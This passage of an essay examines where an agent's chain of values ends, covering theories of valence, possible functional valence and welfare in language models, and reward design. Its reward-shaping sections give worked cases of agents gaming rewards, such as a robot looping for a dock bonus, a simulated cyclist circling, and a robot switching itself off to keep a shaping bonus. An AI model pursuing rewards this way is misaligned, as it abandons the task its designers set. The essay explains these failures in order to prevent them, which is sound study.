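An agent whose motives come from a mechanism may have no good way to choose between them. Suppose the cup-stacking robot has also seen somebody clear a table. It now has a desire to stack the cups and a desire to put them away. If it picks one at random, it will sometimes choose badly, and if it picks again every few seconds, it may finish neither.

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that animals evolved preferences because they have to compare options that differ in kind, such as drinking at a safe pool and feeding somewhere with predators but also potential mates. By a preference he means a state in the animal that represents the value of an outcome or an action. Calories can't serve as a common measure, because sometimes the animal is short of water or time instead, so it needs something more abstract. Spurrett cites some evidence that brains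 have such a measure. In one study of monkeys, neurons that help control eye movements reflected the value of both drinks and social rewards.

He doesn't claim that such values are the only solution. Sea slugs eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that suppresses feeding. One behaviour shuts off the other, so the slug doesn't need to rate its eggs as bad food. But a fixed order of priority rules out trade-offs, as it did for the robot that put avoiding collisions above everything else.

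Scheutz and Sloman's agents make trade-offs without a fixed order and without rating any outcomes. Suppose food with a strength of 3 and a danger with a strength of 2 both lie to the east. If the weight on danger, g, is −1 and hunger has raised the weight on food, h, to 1, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, and the agent moves east. If the agent is less hungry and h is 0.5, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and it backs away. In a version with two resources, such as food and water, simple agents could hardly survive on their own, and agents with both hunger and thirst beat them even without reproduction.

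An agent can settle some conflicts by the strength of its motives, but adding up the directions they push it in doesn't always work. For an agent exactly halfway between two equal food sources, the directions sum to zero. Stacking cups and putting them away have no useful average, so a planner has to choose one.

A designer could fix this by giving each desire a number for its strength and having the planner weigh that number against the resources needed and the chance of success. But these numbers would be very close to ratings. If the strength of "cups stacked" is 5 and doesn't depend on the strength of anything else, it functions as an underived value of 5. Spurrett similarly argues that if animals' drives represent the strength of needs, they play roughly the role he gives to preferences. The conflict objection therefore implies that a capable agent is hard to build without final valuations,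 but it doesn't favour ending the chain at sensed states, since the number can be attached to the cups being stacked.

### Is the motive mechanism a valuation in disguise?

A defender of the regress argument might say that even Sloman's minimal agent has final values, because it values stacked cups for their own sake while "cups stacked" is its goal. This would follow immediately from Pollock's definition of a goal, but we can't learn from a definition whether anything in the agent works like a rating.

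Papineau, in *Human Minds*, gives a more substantial argument. He defines a drive as a state whose purpose is to get an animal to do what helps it obtain a specific outcome. He therefore thinks that a fish's hunger represents getting food, even if the fish can't reason about how to get it. This is a good reason to say that hunger is aimed at something, but it doesn't show that the fish rates getting food above not getting it, because hunger could serve its purpose just by switching on feeding behaviour.

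Values are also too easy to find in behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function if we fit the function closely enough to the behaviour. For example, we could give a robot 1 point for whatever it actually does at each moment and 0 for anything else. By the same method, a stone maximises utility by lying still. Redescribing an agent's motives as values therefore tells us something about the agent only if something it could do, or something we could find inside it, would prove the description false.

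One way to achieve this is to limit what the supposed values can depend on. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend only on the present situation and not on how the agent got there. They proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward of this kind. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a robot always passes two junctions and turns the same way at both, sometimes left twice and sometimes right twice. Let the rewards for turning left be a at the first junction and b at the second, and the rewards for turning right be c and d. The totals are:

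left, left: a + b

right, right: c + d

left, right: a + d

right, left: c + b

The rewards on the two matching routes add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards on the two mixed routes. If both matching routes have the highest possible total, both mixed routes must have it too. These rewards therefore can't explain why the robot never takes a mixed route. Rewards that also depended on the previous turn could explain it, but then we could ask whether the robot keeps any record of that turn.

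Sloman's agent creates a similar difficulty. It stacks cups after watching a child stack them, and it may knock cups over in the same kitchen after watching the child do that. No fixed rating of the kitchen's states explains both. The defender could say that the agent values *achieving its goals*, whatever they are. We can test this, because an agent that valued achieving goals, and understood where its own goals came from, would have a reason to watch only easy tasks, so that its store filled with easy desires. Sloman's agent wouldn't do this even if it understood its own design, because neither the copying nor the selection depends on what it expects to achieve.

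The defender's original suggestion, that the agent values stacked cups for as long as it has that goal, does better. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), goal-directed systems should adapt well to unfamiliar situations. Sloman's agent could do this, since its planner could find a new way to stack the cups if one of its arms broke. So it aims at stacked cups in a way that the hunger agents do not aim at having energy. But it could adapt this way without having any rating, so we should also check whether it drops the goal when pursuing it would mean giving up too much else, and whether it would trade a small chance of stacking the cups for a large chance of something else it wants. If its choices fit a stable set of numbers, and changing one number inside the agent changes those choices as we would expect, then it has a final valuation in every sense that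 matters for the regress argument. The minimal agent would fail these tests, but a version with strengths attached to its desires could pass them.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether it examines behaviour or a model's internal states. One of its reasons is that both methods assume we can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to look for them. This is a serious problem for a trained neural network, whose goals nobody wrote down, but less serious for Sloman's agent, because we can read its program and see whether any part compares outcomes. If two people agree about everything in the program and about how the agent would respond to any change, but disagree about whether it "values" stacked cups, they disagree only about the word.

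An agent could pass all these tests without having any good reason for what it does. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this "radioman" isn't acting by reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. Quinn thought the state may help explain why he turns on a radio but gives him no reason to do so. Smithies and Weiss agree, and also argue that radioman doesn't even desire to turn on radios, because he isn't disposed to feel attracted to doing so.

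## Must a state be felt to be valued for itself?

Smithies and Weiss argue that radioman has no real desire because he lacks the feeling that goes with desire. If they are right, perhaps final values require feelings too. The delivery robot would then have no stopping points, since a program that reads a battery gauge presumably feels nothing.

On the functional view, a state is a stopping point if its underived rating plays the right part in controlling what the agent does and learns. On the experiential view, we can still ask "why care?" about such a rating, and only a pleasant or unpleasant feeling ends the question. "Valence" usually means the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, but supporters of the functional view also use it for anything that does the same job without being felt.

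Haas gives a functional account, on which mechanisms in the brain assign reward and value automatically. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that show a different picture to each eye. People see the two pictures alternate, and a picture associated with a reward tends to appear first or stay longer. The brain therefore seems to use its ratings to settle what the person will consciously see. (The person may still have felt something when they originally received the reward.)

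The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Haas agrees that minds do give a damn, but explains this as assessing how things are going relative to some goal. By that standard, the delivery robot would count as giving a damn about its battery. Supporters of the experiential view would say that this isn't what Haugeland meant.

### From signals to feelings

*The Motivational Regress*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, starts from the planner that stalls because it values nothing for itself. It argues that evolution solved this problem with signals such as hunger and pain, and that these had to be conscious:

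1. The planner needs signals that move it without argument. If anger were only a red tint over everything we saw, it would be one more piece of information and would put no pressure on our decisions.
2. The signals must also be intelligible, bear on decisions that the planner can make, and favour survival and reproduction.
3. To prepare for next winter, the planner needs a model of a lasting self that will be cold or warm when winter comes. Evolution gets the planner to look after the body by making it identify with this self.
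4. Each signal then appears to the planner as something that matters to *it*. Low glucose appears as "my hunger" and an injury as "my pain".
5. A system like this must feel these states, because otherwise they would not motivate it.

The essay accepts that we can describe everything before the last step functionally. Suppose a designer gives the delivery robot a model of itself as a lasting thing, and a rating of −10 for a flat battery that its planner can't ignore. The robot predicts tomorrow's battery level, files the result under "my battery", and plans accordingly. It now has a simple version of the first four steps, and we can still ask whether it feels anything.

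To conclude from this that the agent feels anything, we need a further premise, such as "any system whose signals do all this feels them". Some philosophers accept such a premise because they think feeling something just is being in a state with the right function. But if they are right, the two views agree about every agent with the whole arrangement and disagree only about simpler ones. Someone who rejects the premise can accept the first four steps and say that unfelt signals would have served the same function. The essay includes this in its list of likely objections.

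The blog post *why are we conscious* (2007) discusses a similar suggestion from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, that evolution favoured consciousness because it motivates us by making us enjoy life, fear death and want to explore. But we could conceivably do the same things without consciousness. Humphrey's suggestion may explain why evolution gave people feelings, but it does not show that every motivated agent needs them.

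### Is a reward worth anything to a program?

In *Consciousness matters*, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022) argue that experiences have intrinsic value for the organism that has them. They compare eating a meal with being fed through a drip. Both restore the body's nutrients, but even an unpalatable hospital meal seems to have a value that the drip lacks. They also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which someone offers you a large reward to become a "zombie" that would behave exactly as you do now but feel nothing. Most people would refuse.

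These examples are good evidence that people value experience for its own sake, but not that they value only experience in this way. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry allow that someone might accept the offer to save the life of a loved one, which suggests that people value other things for themselves too. A mother who did this for her son would never feel any joy at his recovery. She might feel relieved just before the change, but a moment's relief would be a strange reason to give up all later experience. Her son's life, which is not one of her own feelings, seems to be a stopping point for her.

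Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also claim that without experience "there is nobody for whom the reward means anything". In their view, a learning program pursues reward only because somebody programmed it to, and the reward isn't rewarding *for* the program. They ask whether we would work for money that we could never spend, just to see the number in our account go up. Most of us would not, but this is because most people value money only for what it can buy. Their example therefore differs from the case of a program that maximises a number for its own sake.

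They accept that valuation doesn't have to be conscious. A bacterium has mechanisms that respond to the value of food, but on their view it doesn't care about food. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "care". If caring includes feeling by definition, then only conscious agents care, but this leaves open whether an agent must feel something for its chain of evaluations to stop.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry discuss the clinical case of TN, a blind man with damage to the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. TN could walk around obstacles in a long corridor without consciously seeing them. Yet he still needed a guide in everyday life, even after he learned about this ability. They conclude that the lack of conscious experience took away his willingness to navigate. But he may have wanted to get about as much as anyone and only lacked a belief he could rely on about where the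 obstacles were.

In a follow-up, *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) concede that unconscious systems could in principle signal intrinsic value. They answer that feelings began as signals of what was good for an organism and later became things that organisms pursue. People eat sugar for the taste long after they have had enough energy, and we can't fully explain this without mentioning the taste.

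That is probably right about people. But an artificial agent, like the robot that aims at its own internal number, need not feel anything to pursue a signal instead of what the signal once indicated. In reply to a related worry, Moncoucy and colleagues say that unfelt versions of these processes would require a different evolutionary history from ours, or are purely conceptual possibilities, but a robot doesn't have our evolutionary history.

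They have better evidence from experiments by the psychologist Lina Skora and others, which suggest that people need conscious awareness to learn which actions bring rewards. However, reinforcement learning programs routinely learn this too, and Moncoucy and colleagues don't think that simple programs of this kind are conscious. So the experiments may show how people learn to value actions, but they don't show that every agent needs consciousness to do so.

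### Sensing pain without minding it

In a rare condition called pain asymbolia, people sense pain but are not distressed by it. According to Moncoucy and colleagues, these patients don't ask for a painful stimulus to stop, and they fail to protect themselves even when it could cause lasting damage. The nerves that detect injury usually work normally. The cause is typically brain damage or a drug that changes how the brain processes pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Some people who have had brain surgery for chronic pain also report that they still sense where they are hurt but no longer care.

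A state can also be unpleasant without the sensation of pain. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) discusses a man whose stroke had left him unable to feel sensations of pain in his left hand. When researchers stimulated the hand with a laser, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. They gave him a list of words that included "hot", "burning" and "slight pain", and he said none of them applied.

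Sensing and valuing can therefore separate in people as well as in robots, and in both directions.

*The Motivational Regress* uses pain asymbolia to show that motivation disappears when valence breaks down. It adds akinetic mutism, in which patients are awake but hardly speak or move unless strongly prompted. One recovered patient said that nothing had "mattered". But these patients seem to lose the feeling and its effects on behaviour together. Supporters of the functional view would expect this too, since they think the patients have lost the mechanism that rates pain as bad. To decide between the views, we need a case in which the mechanism works but the feeling is missing.

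Carruthers thinks that our brains appraise unconscious states all the time. For example, you might come across the word "island" while proofreading an article. It activates memories of a Caribbean holiday, at first unconsciously. Your brain appraises them as good, their positive valence attracts your attention, and you start daydreaming about tropical fish. If the valence helped to make the memories conscious, it must have been influencing your attention before you were conscious of them.

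Carruthers also reports that animals and people can be motivated to do things they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy, so motivation doesn't always depend on pleasure. But these urges might be like radioman's, which push him towards radios without his rating anything as good. They are therefore weaker evidence that an agent can *value* something without feeling.

Human cases may never settle this, because we rarely know exactly what a person feels or what their brain is computing. But we can read the delivery robot's program and test it for final valuations as we would Sloman's agent, by changing its numbers and watching its choices. Because we can do this without knowing whether the robot feels anything, the functional view is the better account of where an agent's chain of evaluations ends. The experiential view may still be right about which agents have anything at stake.

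### Is the injury bad, or the pain?

Even if valence ends every chain of human evaluations, it doesn't follow that people ultimately value their own feelings. Carruthers compares two theories of valence. According to *evaluativism*, it represents something as good or bad, without needing words or concepts. According to *imperativism*, it is a command such as "more of this!" or "less of this!". The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend a version of imperativism in which "this" refers to the experience itself. *Consciousness at sea* attributes a similar view to the philosopher Jonathan Birch.

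Suppose that a hiker is afraid of an approaching bear. The theories give different accounts of the unpleasant part of the fear:

| Theory | What the valence amounts to | What the hiker disvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluativism | "This bear's approach is bad" | The bear's approach |
| Imperativism about experiences | "Less of this experience!" | The experience |
| Imperativism about the world | "Less of this bear!" | The bear's approach |

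If valence is behind all our decisions, imperativism about experiences implies that we make every decision to get or avoid our own experiences. Every chain of evaluations would then stop at an inner state. According to evaluativism, an inner signal carries the evaluation, but the chain can stop at the bear or at an injury.

Carruthers rejects imperativism about the world because the urge to run comes directly from the brain's appraisal of the bear and is separate from the unpleasantness of the fear. He has three main arguments against imperativism about experiences. First, valence carries information about what is good or bad for the organism, which is enough to explain its role in learning and choice without commands. Second, we would expect commands to involve brain areas that plan actions or maintain goals, but valence signals are mainly found elsewhere. Third, the command "less of this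 experience!" should make us look away from a horrible accident, but the accident attracts our attention.

The first argument is the strongest. The second depends on a guess about where the brain would store such an abstract command, and an imperativist could answer the third by saying that curiosity sometimes overrides the command. Moods are hard for evaluativism to explain because depression, like Pollock's situation-liking, seems to have no particular object. Carruthers replies that to a depressed person nothing in the world seems good, and that this fact itself then seems bad.

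Painkillers are another difficulty. Aydede and Fulkerson (2019), in *Reasons and Theories of Sensory Affect*, describe Sally, who burns her finger on a hot pan. She puts ice on the finger, which makes sense if her pain represents the burn as bad. She also takes a painkiller, which does nothing for the burn, so she seems to want to get rid of the experience as well. Carruthers could say that Sally's brain appraises the pain itself as a second bad thing. He gives this kind of explanation for a saint who is mortified by his own pride, since the saint sees his achievement as good and his pride in it as bad. On this account, Sally's evaluations stop in two places, at the burn in her finger and at the pain in her mind.

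Aydede and Fulkerson prefer a third theory, on which a pain is unpleasant because of how the brain processes the information in it. This processing makes Sally want less of the stimulus, prepares her to move, and helps her learn to be careful with pans. They argue that the other two theories work only by relying on functions like these. This seems right for a designed agent. If the robot's program contains a −4 for bumping into someone, nothing about the number makes it a command or a description. We have to see whether the program uses it to predict and avoid collisions, or to predict and avoid readings of −4.

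### Valence in language models

Several recent papers examine whether language models have functional valence. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) uses the term for anything that plays the role of valence, excluding any parts of that role that would make a state conscious. Researchers can then look for functional valence without first settling whether a model is conscious. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that such states would affect models' behavior whether or not the states matter morally.

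It is difficult to tell whether a language model has such a state or only talks as if it does. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) traces how a language model makes decisions about pain and pleasure internally, but acknowledges that the model may only have learned which choices usually go with those words. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) likewise notes that a model with no valence could have learned from human writing to respond as if it had some.

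*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* proposes checking whether different measures agree and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For example, if a model says it dislikes insults and would also give up points in an unrelated game to avoid them, its statement is more likely to reflect a real rating. We would still need to find out whether that rating depends on another, since the model might avoid insults only because they get in the way of its work.

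*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* recommends that people concerned about AI welfare study valence, on the grounds that the question of artificial consciousness is intractable. This is good advice for predicting behaviour, but whether it helps with ethics depends on whether unfelt valence matters morally.

### Does a machine's end give anyone a reason?

A machine might have only one final value, a high number on its internal counter. It might plan well, make trade-offs, and protect the counter from damage. Would we have any reason to help it?

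A hedonist thinks that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, if the machine feels nothing, the counter matters only for its effects on beings that do feel. If the machine enjoys high numbers, its enjoyment is our reason to help, and we would have just as much reason to give it the same enjoyment in some other way.

A hedonist can't judge from the machine's choices whether its life is pleasant. If the machine runs for ever, adding 10 to all its rewards doesn't change what it does, as with the robot that loses 10 for every step with a flat battery. A machine whose rewards run from −10 to 0 can therefore make the same choices as one whose rewards run from 0 to 10. The first looks miserable and the second content, but they may differ only in how somebody wrote the numbers. Human brains are less ambiguous because they process positive and negative valence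 in largely separate networks, as Carruthers notes. A single reward number doesn't separate the two, though a designer could build a machine that does.

On a desire theory, what is good for someone is getting what they want. A desire theorist could say that the machine wants a high number, so we have some reason to provide it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that AI systems might have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious, which would allow this answer. Some philosophers also explain unpleasantness by desire. Headaches, sunburn and nausea seem to share no single feeling, so perhaps what makes them all unpleasant is that we want them to stop. If the wanting is what makes pain bad, a machine that wants something without feeling anything may already have what makes pain bad.

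But this answer strangely implies that a company could give us a million reasons to raise counters by copying the machine a million times. We also couldn't say how strong each reason was, because multiplying a machine's rewards by 100 doesn't change its choices. A desire theorist can avoid these problems by requiring that a desire include something more, such as a felt attraction. The unfeeling machine would then have no desires, and the desire theorist would agree with the hedonist that we have no reason to help it for its own sake.

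A sceptic would say that the machine's having a final value gives us no reason at all. On this view, the machine is like the miser or radioman, whose attachments don't make money or switched-on radios good in themselves. Aydede and Fulkerson report that Brian Cutter and Michael Tye take a similar view of pain, denying that its unpleasantness is in itself a good reason to get rid of it. Their view is much harder to believe, because the pain in Sally's finger seems reason enough to take a painkiller, even if she could have further reasons, such as wanting to sleep.

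The sceptic is right that we can't infer that something is valuable just because an agent values it for its own sake. To make that inference, the hedonist adds a premise about feeling, and the desire theorist adds one about wanting. The hedonist's premise gives more believable results here, since it explains why Sally's pain matters and an unfelt counter doesn't. But it also means we can't say whether the machine matters until we know whether it feels anything.

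## What does a designer gain and lose by valuing states for their consequences?

Whether or not a machine's final values give anyone else a reason to act, its designer has to decide which states it will value for themselves. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot cares only about deliveries. The robot still has to treat the dock as worth visiting, and there are three ways to arrange this:

1. The robot looks ahead. Each time it has to choose, it uses a model of the building to predict where each route leads, and adds up the rewards along the way.
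2. The robot stores estimates. It learns from experience how much reward tends to follow each state, and later just looks the number up.
3. The designer gives the dock final value by adding a reward for reaching it.

In the first two designs, the dock has only instrumental value. In the third, it is a stopping point alongside the delivery.

We can compare the designs using the earlier example, in which γ is 0.9 and the run ends when the robot hands over a parcel for a reward of 10. Here we attach rewards to moves instead of states, so that the robot does not discount the reward for its next move. From the corridor, the robot reaches the dock on the first step, charges on the second and hands over the parcel on the third. The delivery is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to a robot in the corridor, 9 to a robot at the dock and 10 to a charged robot.

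A robot that looks ahead can work this out before its first delivery if its model is right. But the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of moves it looks ahead. If the robot can move in four directions, there are about a million sequences of ten moves and about a trillion sequences of twenty. A good planner saves effort by using the fact that many of these sequences end in the same place, but it still has to calculate a lot before each choice.

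Looking up a stored estimate takes almost no time, but the robot has to learn the estimate first. Suppose all its estimates start at 0. After each move, it replaces the estimate for the state it has left with the reward it received plus 0.9 times its estimate for the state it has reached. On the first trip, only the estimate for being charged changes, to 10. On the second trip the estimate for the dock rises to 9, and on the third the estimate for the corridor rises to 8.1. With this method, a chain of a hundred links would take a hundred trips. (Real systems usually need more, because they move each estimate only part of the way in case the latest result was a fluke. There are also methods that pass the news back faster.)

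The robot's estimates are just as slow to reflect a loss of reward. If the reward for deliveries drops to 0, the robot will set out three more times before its estimate for the corridor falls. A robot that uses a model to plan ahead can change its plans as soon as somebody updates the model.

A reward for reaching the dock gives the robot feedback on its first visit, so the robot learns quickly. This reward is also the hardest value to correct. If the company moves the charger, robots of the other two designs can adapt, but experience can never remove the reward for reaching the old dock, because the robot did not derive it from anything.

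Many systems combine the first two designs by looking a few steps ahead and then using a stored estimate. If the robot looks two steps ahead from the corridor, it predicts that it will be charged, looks up that state's stored value of 10, and gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 without simulating the delivery.

### When the agent's needs change

Stored estimates can also go wrong when nothing in the outside world has changed. *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan, 2001) discusses an experiment in which hungry rats learned to perform two actions in a row to get a food pellet. The experimenters then fed half of the rats until they were full, and let all of them perform the actions without giving out any pellets. The full rats performed the second action much less often than the hungry ones, but they performed the first action just as often, even though it was a step towards food they did not want.

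Before the test, the experimenters gave another group of rats a few pellets when the rats were full and could not perform either action. In the test, these rats performed the first action less often too. They seem to have needed to learn what the pellets were like on a full stomach before this could affect the first action in the chain.

The first action behaves like a stored estimate, because the rats learned its value when they were hungry and it stayed the same when they were not. The second action, however, changed straight away. Another experiment Dayan describes shows the same effect more strikingly. Rats drank sugar water and salt water, one flavoured bitter and the other sour. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives and offered them both flavours in plain water. The rats preferred the flavour that had come with salt, although they had never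 had a chance to learn that salt could satisfy this need.

A designer might try to avoid the problem by including the agent's needs in each state's description, so that the agent stores one value for "salt water when I need salt" and another for "salt water when I don't". Dayan points out that this would not explain the rats' behaviour, since a standard learner would still have to experience the need before learning the right value. Dayan's own model adds a hard-wired evaluator that rates things like food and salt according to the animal's current needs. These ratings compete with the learned estimates.

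For actions further from the reward, Dayan suggests that animals may use either an explicit model of the consequences or a "successor representation", a stored forecast of which states will follow, with later ones counting for less. From the corridor, the robot's forecast would give a weight of 1 to reaching the dock, 0.9 to charging and 0.81 to handing over a parcel. To value the corridor, the robot multiplies each weight by the current reward for that event and adds up the results. If deliveries are worth 10, this gives 8.1. If the reward for deliveries drops to 2, the robot can update the value to 1.62 without making new trips or looking ahead step by step. But if somebody disconnects the charger, the forecast will be wrong until the robot relearns it.

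### Paying for progress

Designers often reward an agent for reaching intermediate states because they want it to learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. It can easily go wrong. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 2 every time it arrives at the dock. Going to the dock and then making the delivery is now worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. But the robot could instead step back into the corridor and return, collecting the bonus on the first step, the third, the fifth and so on:

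2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

A robot that maximises its reward will therefore shuttle between the corridor and the dock for ever, and never deliver a parcel.

Something similar happened when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were teaching a simulated agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping.

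In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a rule that prevents this, which Wiewiora (2003) sets out in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The designer gives each state a "potential", written Φ (phi), which is a guess at how promising the state is. For each move from a state *s* to a state *s′*, the agent then receives an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

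Suppose the dock has a potential of 2 and everything else has a potential of 0. Arriving at the dock pays 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and leaving it costs 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. If the robot arrives and then steps back into the corridor, it gets 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0. (It also pays the 2 when it moves on from arriving to being charged, since these are separate states in the example.) From the corridor, its two plans now compare as follows:

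| Plan | No extra reward | Bonus of 2 per arrival | Ng, Harada and Russell's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge and deliver the parcel | 8.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Shuttle for ever | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |

### Why the rule preserves the best policy

To see why this works for any potentials, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards, with discounting, add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

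The γΦ(s₁) at the start cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second bracket, and the same happens at every later state. After n moves, this leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0 as the run gets longer, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The rule therefore changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best.

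Klassen goes through a proof of the same conclusion that considers one decision at a time. In any state *s*, the rule lowers the value of every available action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. This is true whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, so a policy that is nearly the best with the extra rewards is also nearly the best without them.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses an AI model that interprets images to supply the potentials, notes that every final state must have a potential of 0. Otherwise, the agent can stop before losing the reward it gained from the potentials. Suppose the dock has a potential of 20, and the robot can end its run by switching itself off there. It would get 18 for arriving and never lose the 20 for leaving, so switching off would beat a delivery worth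 8.1. If the "switched off" state has a potential of 0, the robot loses 20 by entering it, and the whole plan is worth 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0.

Potentials that change while the agent is learning can also cause trouble. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* reports that the guarantee still holds for changing potentials, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the designer updates the potential along with the policy. Both can be right, because the terms still cancel if the program uses the same potential for a state when the agent leaves as it did when the agent arrived. If the dock's potential rises from 2 to 5 while the robot is there and the program subtracts 5 when the robot leaves, the loop is worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.7 instead of 0.

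Klassen points out that learning would be easy if each state's potential were its true value. For the robot, these values are 8.1 for the corridor, 9 for the dock, 10 for being charged and 0 once the run is over. Each correct move then gives a total reward of exactly 0, while stepping back from the dock into the corridor gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The robot would only have to compare its next moves. But a designer who already knew these values would not need the robot to learn them, so in practice the potentials are rough guesses, based for example on the distance left to the goal.

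The quality of the guess affects how long learning takes. Wiewiora proves that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same changes to its stored values as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potentials as its stored values. After the same experiences, the two learners also have the same chance of choosing each action, under almost all the methods of choosing actions used in reinforcement learning. If the stored values start too low, the learner may take an extremely long time to reach the goal even once.

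A bonus of 2 for every arrival gives the dock final value. Wiewiora's result shows that under Ng, Harada and Russell's rule, the 2 is just a first guess at the dock's instrumental value, and experience gradually corrects that guess.

Language models can now write reward functions for other learning systems, and these often break the rule. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that the rewards its method generates are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. It warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs. Bonuses given only once avoid this problem but can still change what the agent prefers. For example, suppose the robot is already charged and could hand over its parcel on the first step, for a reward of 10. With a single bonus of 2 for reaching the dock, a pointless detour there would be worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, so the robot would take it.

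*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) similarly criticizes the systems Text2Reward and Eureka because a mistake by the language model can change which policy is best. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, avoids this problem by rewarding only the quality of the finished task. This is the safest choice when the agent gets enough practice to learn from a single reward at the end.

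### When it pays to value the means

Preserving the best policy is useful only if the agent can find and follow it. Many agents can't, because they don't live long enough to learn it or because they misunderstand their world. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied whether a designer should give such agents different final values. In their simulations, the designer measured success by how much an agent ate over its lifetime. Singh and his colleagues tried thousands of reward functions to see which led to the most eating.

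Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put agents in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent could not eat while it was thirsty, and after drinking it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Drinking did not count towards the measure of success, but the best of 3,240 reward functions still made being thirsty slightly worse than not being thirsty. A hungry agent received a reward of −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not.

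The difference of 0.04 acts as a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone included such a penalty. But in some reward functions the penalty was so large that the agents spent too much time drinking and ate less.

In another experiment, the food was in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not eat during that time. The best reward function still gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was half open than when both were shut. Agents with this reward "played" with the boxes in the first half of their lives and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on whether they had eaten had to learn in the second half that opening boxes led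 to food.

These agents stored learned values. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues also tested one that looked ahead. It moved around a small grid with three dead-end corridors. One corridor had a worm at the end, and the agent could see the worm only when it got there. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learned a model of this world and used it to compute the best plan at every step, but the model based its predictions only on what the agent could currently observe. It therefore predicted worms in places where the agent had found them before.

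The table gives the average number of worms that the agent ate in 10,000 steps, over 200 simulated environments:

| What the agent was rewarded for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it had not done recently | 408.7 |

An agent with exactly the designer's values did far worse than one with no values, because it usually got stuck waiting for a worm that wasn't there. The most successful agent had the same faulty model, but its reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking an action it had not recently taken in the same place, so it kept searching all the corridors.

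Ng, Harada and Russell's rule could not have produced this improvement. A planner with a wrong model finds the best plan according to that model, and the rule doesn't change which plan that is. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations.

The size of the difference is more informative than its direction, because the search included rewards for eating alone, so the best reward function it found could not do worse than those. The search also took thousands of simulated lifetimes, which a designer could not run with a real robot in an office. Another remedy would have been to let the agent remember which corridors it had checked since its last worm. It could then have looked for the next one systematically, and a strong desire to do something different would have been a distraction. A designer who gives final value to means because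 of an agent's limitations may have to remove that value when the agent improves.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues cite, give a similar explanation for why evolution made people value eating and sex as well as having descendants.

Animals also seem to value exploring for its own sake. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. This interest lasts even when exploring does not lead to food. Psychologists once thought that animals learned to enjoy exploring because it had led to food or comfort, but an interest learned that way usually fades when the food stops.

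### Rewards that depend on the agent's condition

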